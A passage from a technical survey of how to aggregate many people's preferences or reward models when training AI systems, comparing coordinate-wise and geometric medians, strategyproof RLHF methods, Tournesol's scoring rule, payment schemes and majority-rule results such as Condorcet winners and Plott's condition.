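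Separability is a real restriction. Suppose a person also cares about the total score, so that their loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(e_1^2+e_2^2+(e_1+e_2)^2\big),$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their target is (3,1) and two other people report (0,0) and (2,2). An honest report gives (2,1), which is one point short on helpfulness, for a loss of 1. Reporting 1.5 on harmlessness gives (2,1.5) and a loss of 0.75, because the extra harmlessness partly makes up the total. Border and Jordan show that no clever redesign gets around this. Once preferences may include even small interactions of this kind, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships, where one person's target is always the result.

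Even with separable preferences, a coalition can gain by misreporting. Take the first three ratings of the running example, (0,2), (2,0) and (2,4), whose coordinate-wise median is (2,2). The first two people are each 2 away from it. If the first reports (0,1) and the second reports (1,0), the result is (1,1), which is only 1.41 from each of their targets. Each accepts a worse result on one coordinate, the first on harmlessness and the second on helpfulness, in exchange for a better result on the other. The third person's distance rises from 2 to 3.16.

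When an odd number of people care about straight-line distance in the plane, any rule that is strategyproof, Pareto optimal and treats everyone alike must be the coordinate-wise median for some choice of perpendicular axes. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) cite this theorem, by Peters and colleagues, in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*. Pareto optimal means that no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The geometric median is Pareto optimal and treats everyone alike, but it isn't a coordinate-wise median for any choice of axes, so it can't be strategyproof.

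With three qualities, the coordinate-wise median is no longer Pareto optimal. In the convex hull example, where the reports are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the median is (0,0,0), which is a distance of 1 from each report, while (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is only 0.82 from each. All three people would prefer the second result, but none of them can get it by changing only their own report.

### What strategyproofness costs

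The geometric median minimizes the total distance to the targets, so one way to price the coordinate-wise median is to compare its total with that minimum. Take targets of (−2,0), (2,0) and (0,1). The coordinate-wise median is (0,0), with a total distance of 5, and the geometric median is (0,1), with a total of 4.47. The ratio is 1.118, and Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that it can't be worse for three people. For any odd number $n$, the worst case in the plane is

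$$\sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt{n^2+1}}{n+1},$$

which is 1.20 for five people, 1.28 for nine and approaches 1.41 for large groups. They also proved that no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case. With $d$ qualities, a result by Meir limits the ratio to $\sqrt d$. A loss of at most 20% for a panel of five seems a modest price, and in the running example with a fifth rating of (3,2) there is no loss at all, because both medians are at (2,2).

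Strategyproof rules fall further short of the optimum when the aim is to keep the largest distance small, as it is for the minimax center. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) showed in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* that, for single scores, choosing the lowest score, or any other fixed rank such as the median, is strategyproof and at most doubles the largest distance compared with the midrange.

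No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less than double the smallest possible maximum distance. Suppose two people have targets 0 and 1 and the rule returns some point $p$ of at least ½. (If it returns less, the mirror image of the argument applies.) Then suppose the second person's target is $p$ instead of 1. To do better than double, the rule would have to return a point strictly between 0 and $p$. But the second person could then report 1 and get exactly $p$, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

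A lottery has a better guarantee than a fixed rank. Procaccia and Tennenholtz choose the lowest score with probability ¼, the highest with probability ¼ and the midrange with probability ½. If the scores run from 0 to 10, the expected distance from the chosen score to the farthest one is 7.5, compared with 5 for the midrange and up to 10 for a fixed rank. This lottery is group strategyproof, and no strategyproof lottery has a better guarantee. It would be awkward for training, though, because half the time a single extreme reward model would determine the score.

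Payments could make honesty each person's best choice while keeping the midrange. Procaccia and Tennenholtz suggest charging each person the distance between the midrange with their report and the midrange without it. The payment plus the distance from the person's target to the result can't be less than the distance from their target to the midrange without their report. Honesty achieves this minimum because it moves the result towards the target without passing it. The same argument works for the mean, with any number of qualities. But it assumes that the organisers know how much money a unit of distance is worth to each participant, which is hard to imagine for communities with different values.

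### How much can one person gain under the geometric median?

The fifth person in the running example couldn't gain by lying when their target was (3, 2), but they can with other targets. If their target is (1.7, 3), an honest report gives a geometric median of about (1.69, 2.38), which is 0.62 away from the target. If they report (1.6, 2.41) instead, that point becomes the geometric median, and it is 0.60 away, or about 4% closer.

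El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simpler example with a larger gain. Suppose one person has the target (0,0), a second reports (0,2) and a third reports a point far to the right, say (1000,1). Three unit pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, and the third person's pull always points almost directly to the right. The first person can therefore move the result only within a wedge that opens to the right from (0,2), and an honest report puts the result on the wedge's lower edge.

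| Report | Geometric median | Distance from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), honest | (0.58, 1) | 1.155 |
| (0, −1) | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 |

The false report moves the result along that edge to the point nearest the person's target. An honest report would put the result $2/\sqrt3\approx1.15$ times as far from the target as the false one does.

Their first theorem shows that this ratio has no upper limit. If equal numbers of people are at the four corners $(\pm X,\pm1)$ of a long, thin rectangle, and there are enough of them, someone with the right target can reduce their distance by a factor of more than $(1+X^2)/(8X)$. This bound is 12.5 for $X=100$ and grows without limit as the rectangle gets longer.

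The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the target has to be in a very precise place. In their proof, with $V$ other people, the honest result misses the target by only $V^{-3/2}$, or one billionth of a unit for a million people. Hardly anyone would lie to close part of that gap. With the mean, though, one person can close a gap of any size by lying.

### A bound for many independent people

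The second theorem covers a typical case rather than the worst one, assuming that the other people's reports are independent draws from one distribution. One person can then move the result only within a small, nearly elliptical region around the geometric median. If someone's target is outside this region, an honest report puts the result on the region's edge, but not always at the point nearest the target. If the region is a circle, the honest result is the nearest point and lying gains nothing, but the possible gain grows as the region becomes more elongated.

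To measure this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues take the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance at the geometric median. It describes how strongly the other people resist a small shift in each direction. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which compares the most resistant direction with the least. For two qualities, honesty leaves a person at most

$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt\Lambda}$$

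times as far from their target as the best lie would, up to an error that vanishes as the number of people grows. For more qualities they prove only that the factor in their bound lies between this value and $\Lambda$, but a classical inequality due to Kantorovich shows that the formula is exact there as well.

| $\Lambda$ | Largest gain factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.74 |
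| 100 | 5.05 |

The theorem requires at least five dimensions, a smooth probability density and a finite average distance. The dimension requirement is a technical one that keeps other people's reports from crowding around the geometric median, where the distance function has kinks. It excludes the case of helpfulness and harmlessness alone, so the two-dimensional formula above is only a guide there. Whole-number scores have no smooth density, reward models built on the same base aren't independent, and an ensemble of five is far from the limit of many people. For such ensembles, the theorem helps identify risky situations but does not guarantee the result.

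El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran one numerical experiment, in two dimensions. They drew 500,000 vectors from a Gaussian distribution with variances $c$ and $1/c$, gave 1% of the voting power to 5,000 strategic voters who shared a target, and searched a grid for those voters' best false report. The gain from misreporting rose with $c$, as predicted. This supports the role of elongation outside the theorem's assumptions. But they used synthetic vectors and chose a target that they expected from their theory to be vulnerable, so we can't tell from this experiment how much ordinary participants would gain.

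### Polarized qualities

In the rectangle example, people disagree strongly on the first dimension and hardly at all on the second, so the result moves much more easily along the first. Someone who gives up a little on the second dimension can therefore gain a lot on the first, and their best report lies closer to the line along which the others spread out.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this kind of misreporting could reinforce itself. If everyone misreports this way, the reports become even flatter, which strengthens the incentive to do it again. Eventually, people might ignore every question except the most divisive one. The researchers raise this possibility based on the proof, but don't prove that it happens.

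The incentive to misreport is stronger if the divisive quality is also the one people care about most. Suppose $\Lambda$ is 9, so that the largest gain factor is 1.67. If a person weights errors on the polarized dimension three times as heavily as errors on the other, the effective ratio becomes 81 and the factor rises to 4.56. This is a serious drawback for scores on qualities such as helpfulness and political slant, because slant may well be both more divisive and more important to the participants. The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem because separable weights don't affect its protection against misreporting.

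Their proposed remedy is the skewed geometric median. It applies a linear stretch $\Sigma$ to the reports, computes the geometric median and undoes the stretch. The aim is to make exaggeration on polarized dimensions cost more influence elsewhere. Let $H^\Sigma$ be the resistance matrix after this change, in the original coordinates, and let a person measure their loss as $\lVert S(z-t)\rVert$, where $S$ contains their weights. The third theorem replaces the matrix in the earlier bound with $S^{-1}H^\Sigma S^{-1}$. The incentive to lie vanishes in the limit if $H^\Sigma$ is proportional to $S^2$. (The paper prints $S^{1/2}$, but its own formula and example require the square.)

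Finding a suitable stretch $\Sigma$ is hard because changing $\Sigma$ also changes the geometric median and the resistance around it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable $\Sigma$ exists in general and how to compute it. For the four corners of the rectangle, none exists if people weight both dimensions equally. Stretching the first axis multiplies both diagonal entries of the matrix by the same amount, so $\Lambda$ stays at $X^2$, and tilting the stretch makes $\Lambda$ worse. A single $\Sigma$ also can't suit people whose weights differ. If developers estimated $\Sigma$ from the reports, participants would have a new reason to distort their reports.

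### Tournesol

Tournesol is an online platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Since September 2023 it has used a robust method related to the median. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. It turns each user's comparisons into scores with a generalized Bradley–Terry model, puts the users on a common scale and combines their scores for each video separately. By 2024 it had combined over 190,000 comparisons from more than 10,000 users into scores for over 35,000 videos. Because each video gets a single score, the system does not use the geometric median as such, although Hoang and colleagues say they drew on its principle of one unit of force per person.

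They had good reason not to use the mean, because some scaled scores were more than 30 standard deviations from it. But the plain median is also vulnerable, because many videos have only a few ratings and one person can move the median of a few scores a long way. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that neither the mean nor the median satisfies a condition called Lipschitz resilience, which limits how far each person can move the result to an amount proportional to their voting weight.

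Tournesol's rule meets this condition by adding a penalty for moving away from zero. In its simplest form, which corresponds to the median, it returns the score $m$ that minimizes

$$\frac{m^2}{2L}+\sum_u w_u\lvert m-x_u\rvert,$$

where $x_u$ is user $u$'s score and $w_u$ their voting weight. Each user pulls with a force of at most $w_u$, while the penalty pushes back with a force of $m/L$. Tournesol sets $L$ to 0.1, so adding one user with full weight moves the score by at most 0.1, or about 10 points near the middle of the displayed scale from −100 to 100. The penalty has the same effect as phantom voters spread evenly along the scale, so this simple form is strategyproof for people who want the score close to their own.

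The deployed version differs in two ways. First, it aims at the 20th percentile instead of the median, so a video has to satisfy most users to score well. Hoang and colleagues chose this to favor videos with broad approval over those that half the community loves and the other half hates. Second, it allows for uncertainty about each user's score by weakening that user's pull on the result when the two are close. This is sensible for noisy data, but a more extreme report then pulls harder, which brings back some incentive to exaggerate. Hoang and colleagues prove that each user's influence is limited, but they don't prove that the method is strategyproof.

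Tournesol also had to deal with people who open many accounts. No rule that gives every account an equal say can resist this tactic. Tournesol gives full trust to users with email addresses from domains where it is hard to create many accounts, and these users can vouch for others. Accounts with little trust still count, but the extra weight they get for a video, beyond what their trust justifies, can't exceed two full votes plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. A developer who accepts reward models from outside would need a similar check, because someone who submits three of the five models under different names controls both medians without exaggerating.

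## Does that protection survive when people care about the trained model?

The coordinate-wise median protects against lying when people want the combined vector to be close to their own. But most people who give feedback never see that vector. They see what is written by a policy that maximizes the combined reward. Results about strategyproofness depend heavily on which preferences people may have, a theme of *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), so the median may not protect against lying when people care about what the policy writes.

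Suppose answer A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, answer B scores 0 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores. Weights of (1, 0.99) make A the best answer and weights of (1, 1.01) make B the best, so a change of 0.02 in one weight flips the policy's choice. A penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this change less abrupt. But if the starting model writes both answers equally often and $\lambda=0.01$, the policy still goes from writing A 2.7 times as often as B to writing B 2.7 times as often as A.

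Combined weights that are closer to a person's own can also select the option that person likes less. For example, someone with weights (3, 1) prefers A to B. Combined weights of (10, 1) are 7 away from theirs and select A, while combined weights of (1, 1.1) are about 2 away and select B.

### A lie about a feature nobody cares about

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study people who care about the policy. Each of $k$ labelers has a linear reward

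$$r_i(s,a)=\langle\theta_i,\phi(s,a)\rangle,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ lists known features of answer $a$ to prompt $s$, and $\theta_i$ holds the labeler's weights on those features. Each labeler receives $n$ fixed pairs of answers and picks a winner from each according to the Bradley–Terry model. A dishonest labeler picks winners as if they had different weights. Their utility $J_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that their true weights give to the answers of policy $\pi$.

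Let $D_i$ be labeler $i$'s honest comparisons, $\tilde D_i$ their comparisons under some false weights, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's data. A training method $\hat\pi$ is strategyproof if, for all false weights and all $D_{-i}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i,D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big].$$

It is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if lying gains at most $\varepsilon$.

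The developer wants to maximize welfare, meaning the labelers' average utility. The obvious method is to estimate everyone's weights, take their mean and optimize the policy against it. A five-labeler version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction shows that one labeler can ruin this method. Four labelers care only about accuracy and the fifth cares only about humor, each with a weight of 1. All five give emoji a weight of 0.

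| | Accuracy | Humor | Emoji | Total reward, all honest | Total reward after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 3.98 |

The fifth labeler claims a weight of 4 on emoji and 0 on everything else, which makes B win. This raises their own utility by 0.1 and lowers each other labeler's by 0.99, so true average welfare falls from 0.79 to 0.02. The share of welfare lost approaches 100% as B's humor score shrinks. (The paper's proof sums the utilities instead of averaging them, which overstates the absolute loss but not the share.) Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a labeler can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler.

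The coordinate-wise median of the five weight vectors is (1,0,0) with or without the lie, so under that rule A wins either way.

### The price of ruling out every lie

A strategyproof training method must ensure that no lie helps a labeler, which is much harder than guarding against one particular lie. Suppose there is a single prompt and every possible answer has a feature of its own. A labeler's weights can then rank the answers in any order, so a strategyproof training method would amount to a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that a deterministic, strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship if at least three options can win. A deterministic, strategyproof training method must therefore either always follow the same labeler or always choose from at most two fixed answers.

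Either can be very costly. Suppose the dictator values one answer at 1 and a second at just under 1, while everyone else values the first at 0 and the second at 1. The policy gives the first answer, for an average welfare of $1/k$, although the second would give almost 1. And if only two answers can ever win, everyone may value both at nearly zero. In the worst case, then,

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{k-1}{k},\qquad \frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)}\;\le\;\frac1k,$$

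where $W$ is welfare and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. With five labelers, a strategyproof method can lose 80% of the attainable welfare. More comparisons don't help, because the loss has nothing to do with estimation.

Choosing the dictator by lottery has the same problem. If every labeler has a different favorite worth 1 and all share a second choice worth almost 1, picking a random labeler's favorite again gives labelers an average value of about $1/k$.

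These are worst cases, and ordinary disagreements may do far less harm. The proof also assumes at least three answers that people can rank in any order, so a method might do better on problems with more structure.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues add such structure by assuming that the average feature vectors of all possible policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box with sides parallel to the axes. A policy can then change one feature without affecting the others. If every feature runs from −1 to 1, the best policy sets each feature to 1 when its combined weight is positive and to −1 when that weight is negative, so only the signs of the weights matter.

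If the developer knows the reported weights exactly, the coordinate-wise median is now fully strategyproof. Someone who wants more humor can't turn a negative median positive by lying, because their honest report is already positive. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, the rule is a majority vote on each feature.

Even in a box, a labeler can gain by exaggerating under the geometric median. Suppose three labelers have weights of (0,−3), (0,5) and (40,1) on citations and humor. Their geometric median is about (2.3, 1), so the policy maximizes humor, which the first labeler dislikes. If that labeler exaggerates by reporting (0,−7), the geometric median moves to about (3.4, −0.5) and the policy minimizes humor instead. The coordinate-wise median has a humor weight of 1, and the first labeler can't push it below that.

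In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons. The proposed method, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, does this in four steps:

1. Fit each labeler's weights by maximum likelihood. The result is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, draw an ellipsoid $C_i$ that contains the labeler's reported weights with high probability. It is longest in the directions about which the comparisons reveal least.
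3. Pick one weight vector from each ellipsoid and take the coordinate-wise median. The set $\mathcal C$ contains every median obtainable this way.
4. Rate each policy by its lowest reward under any median in $\mathcal C$, and return the policy with the highest rating.

In symbols,

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\,\langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle,\qquad z_\pi=\mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi(s))].$$

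The pessimism in the last step steers the policy away from answers that look good only because there is little data about them. But estimation error gives labelers a reason to lie again. If a labeler slightly prefers humor, the estimate of that preference may have the wrong sign, and the labeler can prevent this by exaggerating the preference.

The first guarantee limits the gain from any such lie. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

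$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\lVert z_\pi\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\Sigma_i$ describes how much the labeler's pairs vary in each direction. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if some policy relies on a feature that barely varies in the labeler's pairs. Every policy matters here, not just the best one, because the other labelers' reports could lead to any of them.

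The constant $c$ includes a factor of $2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. That factor is about 5 for $R=1$ and 150 for $R=5$, so getting the same bound takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons at $R=5$. More comparisons are needed because, when rewards can differ more, a person may almost always pick the same side, and those choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

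The second guarantee concerns welfare. If everyone is honest, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\lVert z_{\pi^*}\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

The first term accounts for the difference between the median and the mean, and the second accounts for estimation error. The second term grows with the number of labelers $k$, so if $k$ doubles, each labeler must provide about four times as many comparisons to keep it from rising. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the same bound holds when labelers exaggerate, because exaggeration leaves the signs correct.

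The first term relies on a lemma that the median approaches the mean as labelers are added, for any distribution of weights with light tails. This is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. Suppose 60% of labelers put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of 4 on it. The mean is 1 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. The method then minimizes the feature, which gives an average welfare of −1 instead of 1. Convergence to the best policy therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the weights are distributed symmetrically around their mean.

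The paper contains no experiments, so how the method performs with real labelers is unknown.

### When features can't vary separately

The box assumption is hard to satisfy. Return to answers A and B, with features (1,0) and (0,1), and suppose the policy must choose between them. Its possible feature averages form a line segment, because more helpfulness always means less harmlessness. Three labelers have weights of (4,3), (1,0) and (1,3), and the developer knows the reported weights exactly:

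| First labeler's report | Median weights | Policy's answer | First labeler's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,3), honest | (1,3) | B | 3 |
| (4,0) | (1,0) | A | 4 |

The first labeler values harmlessness but gains by reporting that they don't. If the feasible set were a box, a policy could have both qualities in full, and the labeler would have no reason to lie. Here the ratio of the weights determines which policy is chosen, and the coordinate-wise median protects only their signs. More data wouldn't help, since this example has no estimation error.

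*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the reachable set when a policy faces many choices between two answers as a zonotope, the shape formed by adding up line segments, with one segment for each choice. This zonotope is a box with sides parallel to the axes only if the two answers in every choice differ in a single feature. Real answers usually differ in more than one. For example, a more cautious answer is often also shorter and less helpful.

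Their alternative is to let labelers vote on each choice instead of each feature. Utilities add up across choices, and each vote affects only its own choice, so nobody gains by voting against their own preference. In the example, two of the three labelers prefer A, and A wins without anyone lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote has only two options and the labelers' preferences are restricted. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can give each labeler the same welfare as these votes would, exactly or as closely as one likes. However, the developer must know roughly which choices will come up after deployment.

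Letting a random labeler decide each choice is also strategyproof, but it can lose nearly all the attainable welfare if a few people care intensely about something and most others weakly want the opposite. On human preference data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited. These calculations used preferences fitted to people's recorded choices, so they measure how much welfare the rule loses but don't test whether people would lie under a different rule.

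The same analysis shows that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons is strategyproof if labelers always pick the answer they prefer, the training pairs resemble the deployed ones, and the policy chooses between two answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Each comparison then counts as one vote, and labelers cannot give theirs extra weight.

Annotators can still gain by lying when the policy always gives the highest-scoring of three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes this incentive to pooled RLHF's implicit ranking by average win rate, known as the Borda count. In the earlier example, where 65% of annotators rank three answers B, A, C and 35% rank them A, C, B, answer A comes first. If 6% of all annotators falsely claim to prefer C to A, switching from B, A, C to B, C, A, then A's average win rate falls from 67.5% to 64.5%, below B's 65%, and B wins.

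### When labelers want influence

Some labelers may care more about their own standing than about the policy, especially if their standing affects their pay. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models labelers who want as much weight as possible over many rounds. In each round, labelers report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer later learns which was better.

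With this goal, honest reporting is no longer always a labeler's best strategy under the median. Suppose three labelers believe 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the first two report honestly. The third labeler's report can't be the median if it is 0.9, but it might be chosen if it is 0.6. Hao and Duan conclude that all the reports converge on one point, which may not match anyone's belief. This doesn't contradict the earlier results on the median, which assume that people care about its value, not whose report it is.

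Their remedy is to reduce each labeler's weight after every round in proportion to their average squared error:

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\Big(1-\alpha\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat p_{ij}-p_j)^2\Big).$$

Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the labeler's report on pair $j$, $p_j$ is 1 or 0 depending on which answer was better, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Labelers minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A labeler who believes that $p_j = 1$ with probability 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, but 0.30 from reporting 1.

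Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total squared error beyond that of the most accurate labeler. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows in proportion to $T$ under the mean and the median, but only like $\sqrt T$ under their rule. In simulations with 100 labelers, the average regret per round fell towards zero under their rule and stayed well above zero under the other two. Hao and Duan generated the labelers' preferences and the correct answers at random, so the simulations check the mathematics but not how people behave.

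The follow-up by Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, criticizes the median for a different reason. Even if everyone is honest, the median's regret grows in proportion to $T$, because it never learns which people are accurate. Weighting people by accuracy suits the paper's main example, a navigation app that asks drivers about congestion and later checks their reports against road sensors. Communities that disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be have no such sensor, so weighting them by accuracy would require someone to decide which of them is right.

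### Charging people for their influence

Payments don't require a correct answer. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, labelers divide 100% between the possible answers according to how much they like each one. In one example with two answers, one labeler prefers a 60 to 40 split and all the others prefer 20 to 80. The aggregation rule takes the lowest percentage for each answer and rescales, which gives 33 to 67. If the lone labeler reports about 87 to 13 instead, the result is the 60 to 40 split that labeler prefers.

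The proposed mechanism chooses the result with the smallest total distance to the reports, then charges each labeler for the extra distance that their report imposes on the others. For example, suppose distance is squared and four of five labelers want 0.2 for the first answer, while the fifth wants 0.6. If all are honest, the result is the mean, 0.28. The fifth labeler's squared distance from it is 0.102 and their charge is 0.026, for a total cost of 0.128. Reporting 1 would move the result to 0.36 and cut their squared distance to 0.058, but it would raise their charge to 0.102 and their total cost to 0.160.

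This still assumes that labelers care about the distance to the combined opinion, and the paper's experiments don't test the payments. But the paper builds on the classic Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which also works when people care about the chosen answer. Under that mechanism, the labeler who lied about emoji would gain 0.1 and owe 3.96, the total loss to the other four. Converting that charge into money is as hard as it was for the midrange, and labelers would also have to agree to pay for giving feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications, so they turned to the median.

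## Does the majority get its way, and what happens to the minority?

Even if everyone reports honestly, the choice of rule determines how much a minority counts. Suppose, as before, that each community supplies a vector of scores for an answer and wants the combined vector to be as close as possible to its own. If more than half of the communities supply the same vector, both medians return that vector, whatever the others want.

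### A majority that agrees exactly

If $m$ of the $N$ ratings coincide at a point $c$, with $m>N/2$, then the coordinate-wise median is $c$. On every quality, more than half of the scores equal $c$'s score, so the middle score does too.

For the geometric median, compare $c$ with any other point $z$ at a distance $D$ from it. Moving from $c$ to $z$ adds $D$ to the distance from each of the $m$ coinciding ratings. By the triangle inequality, it shortens the distance from each of the others by at most $D$. The total distance therefore rises by at least

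$$mD-(N-m)D=(2m-N)D>0,$$

so $c$ is the geometric median.

The mean equals $c$ only if the other ratings happen to average to $c$, and the minimax center equals $c$ only if the smallest ball around all the ratings happens to be centered there. Suppose 100 communities are split between (8,2), which favors helpfulness, and (2,8), which favors harmlessness:

| Communities at (8,2) and (2,8) | Both medians | Mean | Minimax center |
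|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | (8, 2) | (7.4, 2.6) | (5, 5) |
| 51 and 49 | (8, 2) | (5.06, 4.94) | (5, 5) |
| 49 and 51 | (2, 8) | (4.94, 5.06) | (5, 5) |

With a 90/10 split, both medians are at the majority's position, and the mean is a tenth of the way from there to the minority's. The minimax center is halfway between the two groups, and would be even if one community disagreed with the other 99. If two communities switch sides, changing a 51/49 split to 49/51, the medians move all the way from one group's position to the other's, while the mean moves by only 0.12 on each quality.

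### One quality: the median wins every vote

Most majorities agree on a direction rather than an exact point. Suppose five communities vote on the helpfulness score an answer should get, and their targets are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 10. The median is 3. The communities at 0, 2 and 3 would vote for it over any higher score, and those at 3, 6 and 10 would vote for it over any lower one. The median therefore beats every alternative. An option that beats or ties every other option in pairwise majority votes is called a Condorcet winner.

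The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948 for any odd number of people with single-peaked preferences. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, adds that if each person prefers whichever of two scores is closer to their own target, the majority prefers the one closer to the median. The median voter's preference therefore matches the majority's. With an even number of people, no score between the two middle targets loses a majority vote to another score.

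These communities are voting on a score for one answer. A vote on which of two answers is better can give a different result, because offsets between reward models can make the median score favor the answer that the majority rates lower, as shown earlier.

### Several qualities: majorities can go in circles

With two qualities, there may be no Condorcet winner. Take the first three ratings of the running example, (0,2), (2,0) and (2,4), and compare three possible results:

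| Result | Distance from (0,2) | Distance from (2,0) | Distance from (2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), coordinate-wise median and minimax center | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.85, 2), geometric median | 0.85 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The second and third communities prefer (2,2) to the geometric median. The first and third prefer the geometric median to (1,1). But the first and second prefer (1,1) to (2,2), so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

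Such cycles are normal. For an odd number of people with distinct targets in the plane, Plott showed in 1967 that a Condorcet winner requires one target in the center and the others paired on opposite sides of it. McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without a Condorcet winner, a cycle runs through the entire space. Someone who controls the order of the votes and knows how everyone will vote could lead the group from any point to any other, even one that everybody dislikes. Nehring and Puppe, in *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information*, conclude that in several dimensions there is no hope of finding a Condorcet winner in general, even if all preferences are well behaved.

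Miller thinks that descriptions of majority rule as "chaotic" may be exaggerated. A median line is one that leaves at most half of the targets on either side. A Condorcet winner must lie on every median line, but these lines usually don't meet at a single point. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches them all, and a point beats any other point that is farther from the yolk's center by more than the yolk's diameter. For the three ratings above, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with its center at (1.17, 2) and a diameter of 1.66. The geometric median is 0.33 from that center, so it beats every point more than about 2 from the center. It would take many votes to lead the group far from the center.

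None of the four rules holds a series of votes, so cycles in majority preference don't make their results keep changing. But because of these cycles, some majority would usually have preferred a different result. The coordinate-wise median partly avoids this, because no majority wants to change just one quality of its result. In the example, a majority prefers (1,1) to (2,2), but that switch changes both qualities at once.

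### When one point is central

In the running example with a fifth rating of (10,2), the ratings satisfy Plott's condition. The central rating is (2,2), and the other four form pairs on opposite sides of it, (0,2) with (10,2) and (2,0) with (2,4). The two ratings in a pair don't have to be equally far from (2,2).

A central point like this is the geometric median, because the pulls within each pair cancel, and it is also the Condorcet winner. If both members of a pair were closer to some alternative $z$ than to the center, every point on the segment between them would be too, including the center itself, which is impossible. So at most one member of each pair votes for $z$, and the community at the center votes against it. In the example, (2,2) beats both the mean, (3.2, 2), and the minimax center, (5,2), by four votes to one.

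A small change can break the symmetry. If the fifth rating is (10,3), both medians stay at (2,2), but a majority now prefers (1.98, 2.2). The communities at (0,2), (2,4) and (10,3) are all slightly closer to it, the first by 0.01 and the last by less than 0.003. No other point can be a Condorcet winner either. *Continuous Location Theory Under Majority Rule* proves that, for a finite number of people in the plane, every Condorcet winner is a geometric median, so if the geometric median is unique and loses a vote, there is no Condorcet winner.

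### How far apart are the results of voting and planning?

*Outcomes of voting and planning* (Hansen and Thisse, 1981) compares three ways to choose a location. The Condorcet location wins majority votes, the Weber location is the geometric median, and the Rawls location is the minimax center.

In the plane, a Condorcet location is also a Weber location, so voting does not increase the total distance. Voting can increase it substantially when people must choose from a short list, as in best-of-*n*. Suppose the only options are 0 and 2, and that 49 people have a target of 0 and 51 have a target of 1.01. The majority chooses 2, for a total distance of 148.5, although 0 would have given 51.5.

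The total distance from people to the winner $c$ is at most three times their total distance to the alternative $z$. If $D$ is the distance between $c$ and $z$, everyone who votes for $c$ is at least $D/2$ from $z$, since otherwise they would be closer to $z$. Everyone else is at most $D$ farther from $c$ than from $z$. At least half the people vote for $c$, so choosing it over $z$ adds at most twice the total distance to $z$. *Comparison of α-Condorcet points with median and center locations* gives bounds for networks where people are indifferent to small differences in distance.

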